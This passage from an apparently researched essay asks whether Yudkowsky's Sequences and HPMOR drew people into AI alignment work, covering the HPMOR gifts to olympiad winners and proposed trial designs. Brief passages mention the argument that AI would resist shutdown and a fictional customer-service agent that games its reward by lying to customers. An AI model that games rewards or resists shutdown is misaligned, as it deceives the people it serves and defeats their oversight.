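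Shah discusses another of his early mistakes in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode he recorded with Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI. Both men had once accepted an argument based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, if your choices obey a few plausible rules, you act as if you were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The argument was that a powerful AI would therefore try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. But a robot that only twitches is also maximising a utility function, one that gives the top score to each twitch at the moment it happens, so the theorem alone can't show that an AI will seek power. Shah had spent half a year "under the delusion that this was a valid argument", though he still thought the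 original worry was right in spirit.

Shlegeris had been on LessWrong in 2012 and Shah had run EA groups, but both had made the same mistake. This suggests that effective altruists were passing on arguments from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles, along with their flaws. Shah had certainly come across some of Yudkowsky's work by the time of the podcast, because he called one of Yudkowsky's papers good and one of his talks misleading. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky brought him into the field.

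Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, seems to have got his start through career advice. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), an online profile, reports second-hand that he met Bastian Stern through 80,000 Hours, and that Stern advised him to go into AI because safety work could greatly reduce the risk of human extinction. Hendrycks finished his degree at the University of Chicago in 2018 and started a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. If the profile is right, a conversation led him into the field roughly as HPMOR led others, but we don't know where Stern got the idea.

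Amanda Askell, a philosopher, is a weaker example. She writes on her website that she has been involved in effective altruism since around 2010 and that she works on alignment at Anthropic. She doesn't say that one led to the other.

All three might have become alignment researchers without reading the Sequences. Whether they would have done so if nobody had read the Sequences depends on how effective altruists came to worry about AI.

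### Karnofsky's change of mind

Much of EA began independently of concern about AI. Singer had argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities worked. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can to fight poverty. A movement like EA would probably have existed without Yudkowsky, but it might have paid much less attention to AI.

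Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, has given the most detailed account of how an effective altruist came to take AI risk seriously. He published it in 2016 in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he met several people who told him about the risks of advanced AI, and the views of Yudkowsky and MIRI in particular. He names Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman from this community. They and others also pointed him to "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages in which Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction is the best way to do good.

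Karnofsky enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked the community's way of arguing so much that he wondered if this was a weakness. But he didn't accept its conclusions about AI. He thought that if the danger were real, people with relevant expertise would say so, and hardly any did. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI on LessWrong. One of his objections was that future AI might be a "tool", like a map app that suggests a route while you drive, rather than an "agent" that pursues its own goals.

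In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that researchers in the field were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid that talking about it would make them look unserious, but that they didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published and expected machine-learning researchers to ignore it or pan it, because its message seemed very similar to what MIRI had been saying "without much success", only clearer and more careful. Instead, the book got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a problem. None of the critics Karnofsky saw made his point about tools and agents. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he decided that the strong counterarguments he had assumed must exist did not.

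It's hard to say how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for this. His supporters presented the idea to Karnofsky in 2007 but failed to persuade him for years. A funder looking for neglected global risks in 2014 would probably have noticed *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book about one of them, anyway. On the other hand, Karnofsky learned so much from the book's reception because he had predicted it wrongly, and he had based that prediction on years of watching MIRI make the same case. Without that history, he might have treated the book as another interesting idea. He also gives other reasons for changing his mind, including the progress of deep learning and some improvements at MIRI.

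The Sequences probably played a modest part. Yudkowsky had only recently started them when Karnofsky first heard about AI risk, and MIRI was already seven years old. Karnofsky remembers the posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong as mostly about rationality, and he seems to have heard the case about AI in conversation with people he met. HPMOR can't have started this, because Yudkowsky began it three years later.

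Karnofsky's new view of AI also raised his opinion of effective altruists. He had thought of AI risk as "a strange obsession of the community" and now saw it as an example of real early insight, which was one reason Open Philanthropy decided to fund the growth of EA. If some of that money helped university groups expand, those groups may owe part of their success to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, even with students who never read him. Karnofsky documents how his opinion changed, but the effect on the groups is an inference. He was also impressed by the community's work on farm animals and pandemics, and might have funded it for those reasons alone.

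### What *Superintelligence* owed to Yudkowsky

Karnofsky says that Bostrom's argument resembled MIRI's, which doesn't prove that Bostrom borrowed it. Better evidence is that *Superintelligence* discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length and attributes it to Yudkowsky. The two men had also written a chapter together on the ethics of AI, and Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited.

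But Bostrom was interested in the subject before he had much to borrow. He published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in 1998, and in a 2003 paper he described a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because someone gave it the goal of making them. He could also draw on the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom would probably have written a book about superintelligence even if Yudkowsky had gone into another line of work, though it might have included less about which goals to give such a machine.

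Bostrom's clearest debt to Yudkowsky is coherent extrapolated volition, which dates from 2004, two years before the Sequences began. So Bostrom could have written much the same book without the Sequences and HPMOR, as long as Yudkowsky still had his earlier papers and his institute. The book might have had fewer readers, since LessWrong was full of people who wanted to read it, but nobody seems to have measured how much they added to its readership.

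Effective altruists had other ties to LessWrong. In mid-2010 somebody posted an article there on giving generously and effectively, and later that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. MacAskill wrote on LessWrong about Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours in 2012. In Oxford, Bostrom's institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, employed Ord, and for years shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

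These ties show that the communities knew each other, but the influence could have run in either direction. Karnofsky thinks charity was a rare topic on LessWrong before 2010, so effective altruists may have changed the forum's interests too. An adviser at 80,000 Hours who wanted to learn about AI could have gone to Bostrom's office and asked him, without reading the Sequences. Even the large share of early EA Survey respondents who had come through LessWrong is hard to interpret, because the organisers advertised the survey there.

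### A world without Yudkowsky

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a short piece of speculative fiction on the EA Forum, imagines a world where Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom or to the founders of the AI companies. As a result, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, several years later than in reality, and nobody discusses catastrophe. In 2025 a telecoms company rewards its customer-service agent for closing tickets quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. A few laboratories eventually pay for research on models that game their targets, but only because failures cost them money. By 2028 AI has nearly caught up with some of the fastest forecasts in our world, and people start to see safety as urgent when it's probably too late.

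The author says explicitly that the story isn't evidence, and wrote it in reply to people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for speeding up AI. The author thinks a later start would have given no extra time for safety work, because nobody would have been doing that work.

One commenter thought the world would have looked much more familiar without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement. AI might be six months to a year behind by 2025, with different people and companies in the lead. The commenter noted that introductory philosophy classes already covered thinking machines, films were full of robot uprisings, and Kurzweil was predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky had introduced founders to funders, but others were pursuing similar opportunities. The author replied that founders matter more than this, and that companies whose founders worried about safety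 have behaved very differently from the rest. Other people have guessed that rationalists sped up AI by five years, or by ten to forty. These guesses are so far apart that we can only check what each side has to assume.

The story requires much more than Yudkowsky's absence. Its author also stipulates that Russell and Hinton never worried, although neither seems to have needed the Sequences to start, and has to assume that nobody would have founded a company like DeepMind. Yudkowsky did help DeepMind, whose founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In February 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with getting many people interested in AGI. (Altman was partly teasing him, since Yudkowsky wanted to stop such companies.) But Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, traces his own interest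 to a book by Kurzweil.

The commenter's side has to assume that someone else would have drawn attention to the risks. The evidence that anyone would have done so before about 2022 is poor. In 2014 Karnofsky had the impression that many of the points in *Superintelligence* were new to machine-learning researchers, and in 2022 most of the researchers Gates interviewed still hadn't heard of AI alignment. The profession was this slow even with Yudkowsky and Bostrom trying to get its attention, so it would hardly have been faster without them.

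The commenter also expected less attention to doom and less work on alignment, so the two sides disagree only about how much less. The companies matter too, since Turner, Kumar, Nanda and Shah have all worked at DeepMind, and Saunders worked at OpenAI. In the world of the story, a student who still became worried about AI would have had trouble finding a job working on it.

The claim that a researcher would have come to alignment through effective altruism anyway is more plausible for 2023 than for 2012. In 2012, the effective altruists who cared about AI had mostly learned about it from people around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A researcher who had never read the Sequences might still have met one of them, but if Yudkowsky had never existed, she would probably have met people focused on malaria instead. By 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning the public about AI, and effective altruists would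 have had trouble ignoring them. Someone who joined an EA group that year would probably have heard about alignment even without Yudkowsky.

The years in between, 2015 to 2018, are the hardest to judge, and Rose thinks most of the effects in the 2020 survey fall there. Suppose that, without Yudkowsky, effective altruists had turned to AI three years later. A student who joined her university group in 2015 could have graduated in 2018 having heard mostly about poverty and factory farming. Removing only HPMOR would have changed much less. Karnofsky and Bostrom came to their views without it, so the same student would very likely still have found an EA group that worried about AI.

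## Has anyone tested what giving people the books does?

Nobody seems to have given HPMOR or the Sequences to some people but not others and then compared how many in each group became alignment researchers. At least two projects have offered HPMOR to gifted young mathematicians and scientists, and either could have been an experiment with more planning.

### A prize for 650 contestants

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin of EA Russia asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, for $28,000 to print copies of HPMOR. The organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg were willing to hand them out as prizes. About 650 contestants would each get the whole novel in four hardback volumes, at up to $43 a set.

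Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund who also worked on LessWrong, explained why he supported the request in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). He said that many of the best people in his community had come to it through HPMOR, including some of the fund's managers and some grant recipients from the same round. (One of that round's grants, for $30,000, went to Alex Turner for his thesis.) He also thought the novel was unusually good at teaching scientific reasoning, because readers see characters form a hypothesis, make a prediction and drop the hypothesis when the prediction fails, and can work out much of the plot before the end.

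He thought the contestants were a promising audience because they were very intelligent and still young enough to change their plans. He was least sure about Yagudin's team, which he didn't know. But he understood that they were coordinating with the people who had already printed HPMOR in Russian, and this reassured him.

A critic on the EA Forum objected that there was no evidence this was a good use of $28,000, let alone one of the best. The critic argued that books by Singer or MacAskill were cheaper and more relevant for interesting contestants in effective altruism, and that Singer's TED talk was free. The critic also thought that contestants needed lessons in reasoning less than anyone else, if that was the aim.

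Habryka replied that he didn't want to recruit teenagers into a movement and thought it would be wrong to try. He wanted them to think better, and to think about the long-term future at all. He had taken part in summer programmes for olympiad winners and was confident that the winners lacked some of the skills in the book. HPMOR was also a practical choice because some of the organisers had read and liked it. Yagudin doubted that they would have given out the critic's alternatives.

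The critic was right that the evidence was missing, but nobody had tested the alternatives either, such as showing olympiad contestants a TED talk. Habryka's evidence was a list of success stories, which has the same weakness as the surveys. The organisers' enthusiasm was a good reason to pick HPMOR over other books, but it isn't evidence that HPMOR changes anyone's career.

The gift was still a cheap bet. Suppose that 0.5% of the contestants would become alignment researchers anyway, and that reading the novel doubles their chances. If all 650 read it, the field gains about three researchers, for less than $9,000 each. If one in ten reads it, the cost rises to about $86,000 each. These figures are invented, but a funder could reasonably accept those odds. But nobody would notice three extra researchers among 650 people ten years later, so even a successful gift would have produced hardly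 any evidence that it worked.

Other commenters worried that the contestants wouldn't read the books. The set had about 2,000 pages and weighed around two kilograms, and some preferred a booklet with the opening chapters. Habryka thought a large prize would make a better impression. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the novel from a link. One commenter liked the idea of trying both at some point. Yagudin said he had no time to experiment in Kyiv but would consider the suggestions for St Petersburg. If he had given out the two versions at random there, he could at least have learned which one more people finished.

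The fund didn't pay the $28,000 in the end. Its managers had recommended the grant, but the Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve it and was still deciding when a private donor offered to pay instead. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019), the original announcement, included the grant in a total of $923,150. The Long-Term Future Fund now gives the total as $875,150, which leaves out the $28,000 and a $20,000 grant to someone else.

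There seems to be no public record of how many of the books reached contestants at either olympiad. The organisers postponed the 2020 olympiad from July to September because of the pandemic, and then held it online, according to IMO 2020's *61st International Mathematical Olympiad Saint-Petersburg Russia* (2020). The contestants never gathered in St Petersburg to collect a prize, though somebody could have posted the books. One commenter later wrote, mistakenly, that the olympiad had been cancelled, and concluded that most of the donor's money should have gone back.

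Habryka had said he wanted to see how the gift worked out before paying for books at other competitions. The same commenter doubted that the team could contact the recipients. If it couldn't, nobody could have found out the result.

### Copies for Russian olympiad winners

That commenter was Mikhail Samin, who ran a separate and much larger project. He printed 21,000 three-volume copies of HPMOR in Russian, paid for by what he calls the most funded crowdfunding campaign in Russia's history. His team's work had reassured Habryka, but Samin says the team never coordinated with Yagudin and that he was surprised to learn of the grant.

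Samin (2025) explained in the comments on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR* that his team had distributed about 15,000 copies by January 2025, mostly to people who had backed the campaign. The team began sending copies to olympiad winners in December 2022. About 1,500 winners of Russian and international competitions in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry had since received one, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics.

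Samin had the winners' contact details but no time to use them, so he posted *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR* to ask someone else to take over. He wrote that the only follow-up had been an email to some winners still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows.

Samin says that, anecdotally, "approximately everyone" of Russian origin who now works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He also mentions an informatics gold medallist who had recently contacted him while working through ARENA, a course in technical skills for alignment research. But one IMO medallist disagreed with the whole plan, because they didn't think olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. Another, who had come to AI safety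 partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, thought the plan was very reasonable.

Samin probably knows many of the Russians in the field, but he also printed the novel, so its fans have more reason than other people to contact him. He thinks that Russian teenagers who like mathematics and computing often like HPMOR. In that case, most Russian alignment researchers would have read it even if it had no effect on them, though he claims it did. The claim is more believable for Russia than for Britain or the United States, because a Russian teenager had fewer chances to join an EA group or meet an alignment researcher. Someone could check it fairly quickly by listing the researchers of Russian origin and asking each of them.

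Samin also asks recipients for feedback some time after their books arrive, and in May 2026 published data on LessWrong under the title "What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?" Readers' opinions are useful for deciding whether to send more copies, but they can't show an effect on careers. A winner might give the novel top marks and still go to work for a bank, as she had always planned, while another might dislike it but remember one idea from it years later, when a friend mentions alignment.

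Counting how many recipients later enter the field wouldn't answer the question either, because Samin sent copies only to winners who asked for them. Some had already read the novel and wanted it on paper. Many also asked for *The Precipice* or Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, both of which argue directly that AI could be catastrophic. If 20 of the 1,500 are alignment researchers in 2035, they may have requested the books because they already cared about these subjects, or Russell's book may have persuaded them. Winners who didn't ask for a copy are a poor comparison group because they may have been less interested to begin with.

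A later mailing gives some evidence of what recipients do, rather than what they think of the novel. Samin's group bought 1,500 copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Russian and offered them by email to 1,700 olympiad winners who had already received HPMOR. Within days it had shipped 173 printed copies and sent out 43 e-books, so up to 13% had accepted, which is a decent response rate. But the group didn't make the same offer to winners who had never received HPMOR, so we can't tell whether the novel affected how many accepted.

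### What training programmes have published

AI safety training programmes have more money than these book projects and keep better records, but in 2026 an evaluation specialist new to the field audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison group. None had followed up rejected applicants, matched participants with similar outsiders or chosen participants at random. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on asking participants.

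MATS was one of the most open of the 17. It reported that 46% of alumni had answered its survey and that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor thought the 30% figure might be the most important in the report, because people willing to do months of unpaid research are also likely to enter the field on their own. MATS might therefore be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as the effect of its training.

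That's a reasonable suspicion, but the 30% doesn't prove it. Someone might be willing to work unpaid because she can see no other way in, in which case MATS would matter more to her than to anyone. The low response rate is a more definite problem. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, defends the programme with an older figure, that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. If only 46% of alumni respond, the share of all alumni who would say this could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. "Possibly" is also a very weak answer to count as a success.

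Kidd's main reply was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but never published the results. The auditor answered that speed is easier to study than whether MATS brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out, since anyone can compare how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field.

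The auditor recommended a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 80. People who scored 81 and people who scored 79 are probably almost equally able and keen, but only the first group got in. If 40% of those just above the line work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 30% of those just below it, getting in probably accounts for the difference. Programmes already have the scores, and most people's jobs are public. But a typical cohort has only a few dozen people, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

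Someone who had selected applicants for similar courses objected that this method would compare only the weakest people accepted with the strongest people rejected, while the best three people in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 together. The auditor replied that the best three are also the most likely to have succeeded without the course. Both points are plausible, but nobody has published the data to test them.

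Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. Kidd was reluctant, saying that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose the strongest people, that useful results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities. These objections don't apply to looking up what happened to the people MATS has already turned away.

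Regression discontinuity won't work for HPMOR because anyone can read it online. Nobody has to apply, so there are no scores and no rejected applicants to compare with readers. Samin's project comes closest to having a cut-off, since students who win an olympiad can get a copy and those who just miss a prize usually can't. But winning also helps students get into good universities and meet other winners, so a comparison would mix the effect of the book with that of the prize.

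### Offering the book at random

A better test would start with a list of olympiad winners and offer HPMOR to a random half of them. The others could be offered a popular mathematics book in the same way, so that both groups receive a present and an email. Five and ten years later, someone who didn't know which book each person had been offered would look up what they were doing. The researchers would publish their definition of alignment work before starting, and would count everyone in their original group, whether or not they had read the book.

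This would be fair to the winners, since those in the second group could still read HPMOR free online. It would also subtract from the total any recipients who avoided the field because the gift put them off. In the discussion of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR*, one commenter said that seeking out such high-value targets "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin answered that he only wanted capable people to hear about the problem and judge for themselves whether to work on it.

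The difficulty is that so few people become alignment researchers. If a share $p_0$ of the comparison group enters the field, and a share $p_1$ of those offered the novel does, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the book does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the formula gives about 4,700 people per group. The trial would then be comparing about 24 new researchers with 47, and smaller groups would make it hard to tell such a difference from luck. The two competitions Yagudin chose have about 650 contestants a year in total, so finding 9,400 people would take more than 14 years, even if nobody competed twice.

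Those numbers assume that everyone who is offered the novel reads it and that nobody in the other group does. The table shows what happens if reading still doubles a person's chances but these assumptions fail:

| Who reads the novel | Entry in the comparison group | Entry in the group offered it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered it, nobody else | 0.50% | 1.00% | about 4,700 |
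| Half of those offered it, nobody else | 0.50% | 0.75% | about 15,600 |
| 90% of those offered it, 40% of the others | 0.70% | 0.95% | about 20,500 |

The last row may be the most realistic for Russia, where Samin guesses that a fairly high percentage of pupils at some schools already know about the book. A large enough trial could still estimate what reading does, by dividing the difference in entry by the difference in reading:

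$$\frac{0.95\%-0.70\%}{90\%-40\%}=0.5\text{ percentage points}$$

This is the effect on people who read the novel only because somebody offered it to them, not on those who find it for themselves.

Lending between friends would also make a trial harder, because an olympiad contestant who loves the novel will probably lend it to a teammate, who may be in the other group. Offering the same book to a whole team would reduce this problem, but teammates tend to have similar careers, so the trial would need more people. With teams of six and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' outcomes, each group would have to be 25% larger.

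Samin's 1,500 winners would have made two groups of 750. A trial of that size would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the novel raised entry from 0.5% to about 2.2%, more than four times the rate. It could detect proportionally smaller effects on more common outcomes. If 5% of winners would normally apply for a summer camp or an introductory course on AI safety, and the novel raised this to 10%, about 430 people per group would be enough, and the results would arrive in a year or two. But these early steps may not lead to careers, just as stated interest in alignment didn't predict action in Gates's interviews.

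### Cheaper comparisons

Researchers could also look for events that exposed some people to the writings and not others, such as translations. By 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, both the Sequences and HPMOR had been translated into Russian. If the writings bring people into alignment research, the number of researchers from Russian-speaking countries should have risen faster after the translations appeared than the number from countries without translations. Much of the data already exists, because Olympiad results are public and economists have matched them with records of doctorates and major prizes.

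But the translators were already enthusiasts, and Moscow's rationalists also opened Kocherga, a café and community centre whose events drew about 100 people a week. A rise in Russian alignment researchers might be due to those events, or to whatever had made Russians interested enough to translate the essays, rather than to the translations. Many of the teenagers most likely to enter the field could also have read the originals in English. IMO teams would also be too small a sample. A country sends at most six people a year, or 60 in ten years, and at an entry rate of 0.5% the expected number of alignment researchers among them is less than one. A study would need much longer lists of people, such as everyone who reached a national final.

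The Kyiv olympiad has the same weakness. If the books did arrive, someone could compare the roughly 200 contestants of 2019 with those of the years before and after. At the rates used above, though, we would expect one of the 200 to become an alignment researcher without the books and two to do so with them.

It would be more efficient to start with people who are already in the field. Epidemiologists study rare diseases this way in case-control studies, which compare the pasts of patients and similar healthy people. A study of alignment researchers could match each one with someone from the same olympiad team or university course who went into other work, and ask both whether they had read HPMOR or the Sequences before they were 18. If 20% of the comparison group had read them and reading doubled the odds of entering the field, about 33% of the researchers would have read them. A study with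 170 people in each group would be large enough to detect that difference.

Comparing researchers with their old olympiad teammates would take a few hundred emails, rather than ten years of following 9,400 teenagers. Matching wouldn't remove all the self-selection, because two teammates can differ in how much they worried about AI at 15. Researchers may also remember the book better than people in other fields do. But the comparison would include readers who went into other work, whom the surveys of successful careers leave out. If researchers were no more likely than their teammates to have read HPMOR at school, it would be hard to believe that the novel brought many of them into the field.

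## Did the writings improve the pool of researchers, make some more visible, or keep others away?

A count of the people whom the Sequences and HPMOR brought into the field would leave out part of their effect, because one excellent researcher can contribute more than ten ordinary ones. Oliver Habryka, who backed giving HPMOR to olympiad contestants, said that many of the best people in his community had come to it through the novel. HPMOR may appeal to people who were already able, make them better at research, or just make them easier to notice for Habryka, a fund manager who worked on LessWrong. His observation also leaves out able people whom the same writings put off, because he would never have met them.

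A funder would want to know which of these is true. If HPMOR attracts able people, offering it to more of them makes sense. If it improves their work, researchers already in the field should read it too. But if it only makes its readers more visible, the money would do more good spent on finding researchers nobody has noticed.

| What the writings may have done | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
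| Attracted people who were already able | Before they read anything, readers who later entered the field had better marks or olympiad scores than other entrants |
| Made readers better researchers | Readers do better work than non-readers with the same earlier record, according to judges who don't know who read what |
| Made able people easier to notice | Employers and funders rate the same work more highly, or look at it sooner, when they know its author from LessWrong |
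| Put people off | People with the right skills read some of the essays, or met their fans, and then turned down work they would otherwise have taken |

Nobody seems to have collected this evidence, and comparing readers and non-readers already working in the field could mislead. In an invented example, 100 readers and 100 non-readers apply for jobs, and the two groups are equally able. Employers know the readers from LessWrong, so they hire the best 20 readers but only the best ten non-readers. Two-thirds of the new researchers are then readers, which makes the essays look like a good source of talent. But the ten weakest readers hired are worse than every non-reader hired, so the average reader in the field is slightly worse than the average non-reader. An economist who saw this pattern in real data might suspect that employers favoured readers, but it would also appear if the essays had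 attracted weaker people.

### Were the readers abler to begin with?

To allow for differences between people in its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave each of the 217 respondents a weight, its best guess at how much good their career would do from a longtermist point of view. Two people with weights of 50 were meant to count as much together as one person with a weight of 100. Open Philanthropy says one adviser looked at everyone's career history and plans and suggested all 217 weights, in most cases without knowing much about the person. Other advisers gave their own figures where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Its staff found the exercise "weird and risky", and showed the weights only to a small group.

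They calculated each measure of credit with and without the weights. For the share of respondents who mentioned an influence, the two versions are related like this:

$$\frac{\text{weighted share}}{\text{unweighted share}}=\frac{\text{average weight of those who mentioned it}}{\text{average weight of all respondents}}$$

If the people who mentioned Yudkowsky's work had twice the average weight, the weights would double his share. If his share were the same with and without the weights, that would mean the advisers considered his readers no more valuable, on average, than the other people in the survey.

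The two versions differed "a moderate amount", according to Open Philanthropy. Influences that helped many people generally also helped a large share of those with the highest weights. The clearest exception was OpenAI, which did much better with the weights because its employees tended to have high ones and to credit their employer. Written works did slightly worse with the weights in one breakdown of the credit and about the same in three others. Those breakdowns combine all authors, so they don't show whether Yudkowsky's readers had higher weights than Peter Singer's. But they provide no evidence that books in general brought in people whom the advisers rated unusually highly.

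A few respondents had far higher weights than the rest, so the weighted results depend heavily on a handful of guesses. When Open Philanthropy left out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, about whom it tended to know least, the main results barely changed.

A bigger problem is that the weights partly measure how well known someone was. People who had done longtermist work for longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive, while the advisers assumed that newcomers they knew little about were closer to average. Being known also affected who was surveyed. Advisers were supposed to recommend someone only if they would spend at least a few hours a year helping that person, and would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see that person barred from the field. Advisers could not feel this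 way about someone they did not know. If the Sequences brought in many weak researchers, or a few brilliant ones who kept to themselves, the survey would have missed both.

Even experts who have met a junior researcher find it hard to tell how good they will be. Lawrence Chan, then at the Alignment Research Center, collected evidence of this in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). The best evidence comes from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they met, always before 2021. For each one, the researcher guessed how promising the person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale.

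On average the ratings rose by only 0.05 points, so the researcher had not been too harsh or too generous overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is a lot when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Suppose the changes follow a bell curve and don't depend on each other or on the first rating. Then if two juniors start one point apart, the chance that the lower one ends up ahead is

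$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{1.37\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 30\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The real chance is probably higher, because people with low first ratings tended to rise and those with the highest tended to slip a little.

Both sets of ratings have problems. The researcher reconstructed the first impressions years later, knowing how people had turned out, and could easily have remembered those impressions as more perceptive than they were. The later ratings often came from Google searches, so someone who had done good work in private would still have looked unpromising. Habryka's claim about HPMOR's readers is also an impression and probably has similar errors.

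Olympiad results are better evidence of early ability, because examiners mark the papers before the contestants have research reputations. In "Invisible Geniuses" (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers later and 4.5% more citations. Contestants from poorer countries published much less than those from rich countries with the same score, so talent alone was far from enough.

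If Russian olympiad winners like HPMOR as much as Mikhail Samin thinks, the novel does reach people who would be good at research. But they were good at mathematics before they read it, and publishing in mathematics isn't the same as doing useful work on alignment. Chan avoided science subjects at school, never entered an olympiad and couldn't program when he started university. He later worked at Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, and by early 2023 he had contributed, within a year, to at least five papers he was proud of. Anyone who looked for alignment researchers only among olympiad winners would have missed him, though one exception doesn't refute a trend.

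### Did reading make them better?

Graduates of selective American colleges earn more than other graduates, but this seems to be due more to the ability and ambition that led students to apply, and colleges to accept them, than to where they studied. In 2002 the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who had applied to similar colleges, and had been accepted and rejected by similar ones, but had enrolled at different places. Those who chose a less selective college later earned about as much as those who chose a more selective one. The exception was students from poor families, who earned more if they went to the more selective college.

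People who finish the Sequences are a bit like students at a selective college. Reading several hundred essays about reasoning takes patience, which would help them in research even if the essays had taught them nothing. To apply Dale and Krueger's method, we would compare them with people who were just as likely to read the essays but happened not to. For example, we could compare students who attended a rationality camp with those who were accepted but had to cancel because of a broken leg or a visa problem. Dale and Krueger's exception might apply here too, since a teenager who knows nobody interested in these questions probably gets more from the essays than one whose friends already argue about them.

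In a longitudinal study it published around 2015, CFAR asked people the same questions before they attended one of its workshops and about a year afterwards. On average, they reported greater well-being and emotional stability. But the study had no comparison group, and people may sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly, so they might have improved anyway. Being happier also doesn't necessarily make someone a better researcher.

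Lightcone estimates that its forums cut the time needed to learn the field from over 200 hours to 20 or 30. This estimate is about speed, not ability, and even if it's accurate, the saving is about four and a half weeks of full-time work. That could easily determine whether a busy student tries the subject at all, but it's small compared with the years a researcher spends learning to choose good problems.

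Lightcone Infrastructure is more cautious about whether LessWrong makes its readers think better. As a rough test, it asks whether subjects that LessWrong took up early turned out to be important, and it lists AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, the replication crisis and COVID-19. The list is impressive, but Lightcone compiled it in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the subjects that excited people on LessWrong and came to nothing. LessWrong may also have attracted people who were already good at spotting important subjects.

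Kirchner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field's emphasis on sharing work quickly had scattered the research over many places and made it hard for newcomers to find their way around. Their own collection included 2,138 pieces from the Alignment Forum, 707 preprints and more than 1,300 posts from blogs and personal websites. This doesn't contradict Lightcone, because a student could have learned the basic ideas in a week by 2020 and then had no idea which of the next 2,000 posts to read.

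Some of what readers learned may have made them worse researchers. One example is the invalid argument about utility functions that misled Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris. According to Transformer, academics who study language processing complain that the newcomers who have rushed into interpretability don't engage much with the academic literature and tend to reinvent existing methods.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of AI experts, contains a similar hint. Its safety researchers knew less about machine learning than the other experts did, especially about harder topics like Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on each other. But there were only about ten of them, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, and they may just have been younger. Nobody asked them whether they had read Yudkowsky, either.

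### Who gets noticed?

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently vetted applicants for his new team. He told Transformer that when a stranger applies, he has to work out from scratch whether they are any good, but "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".

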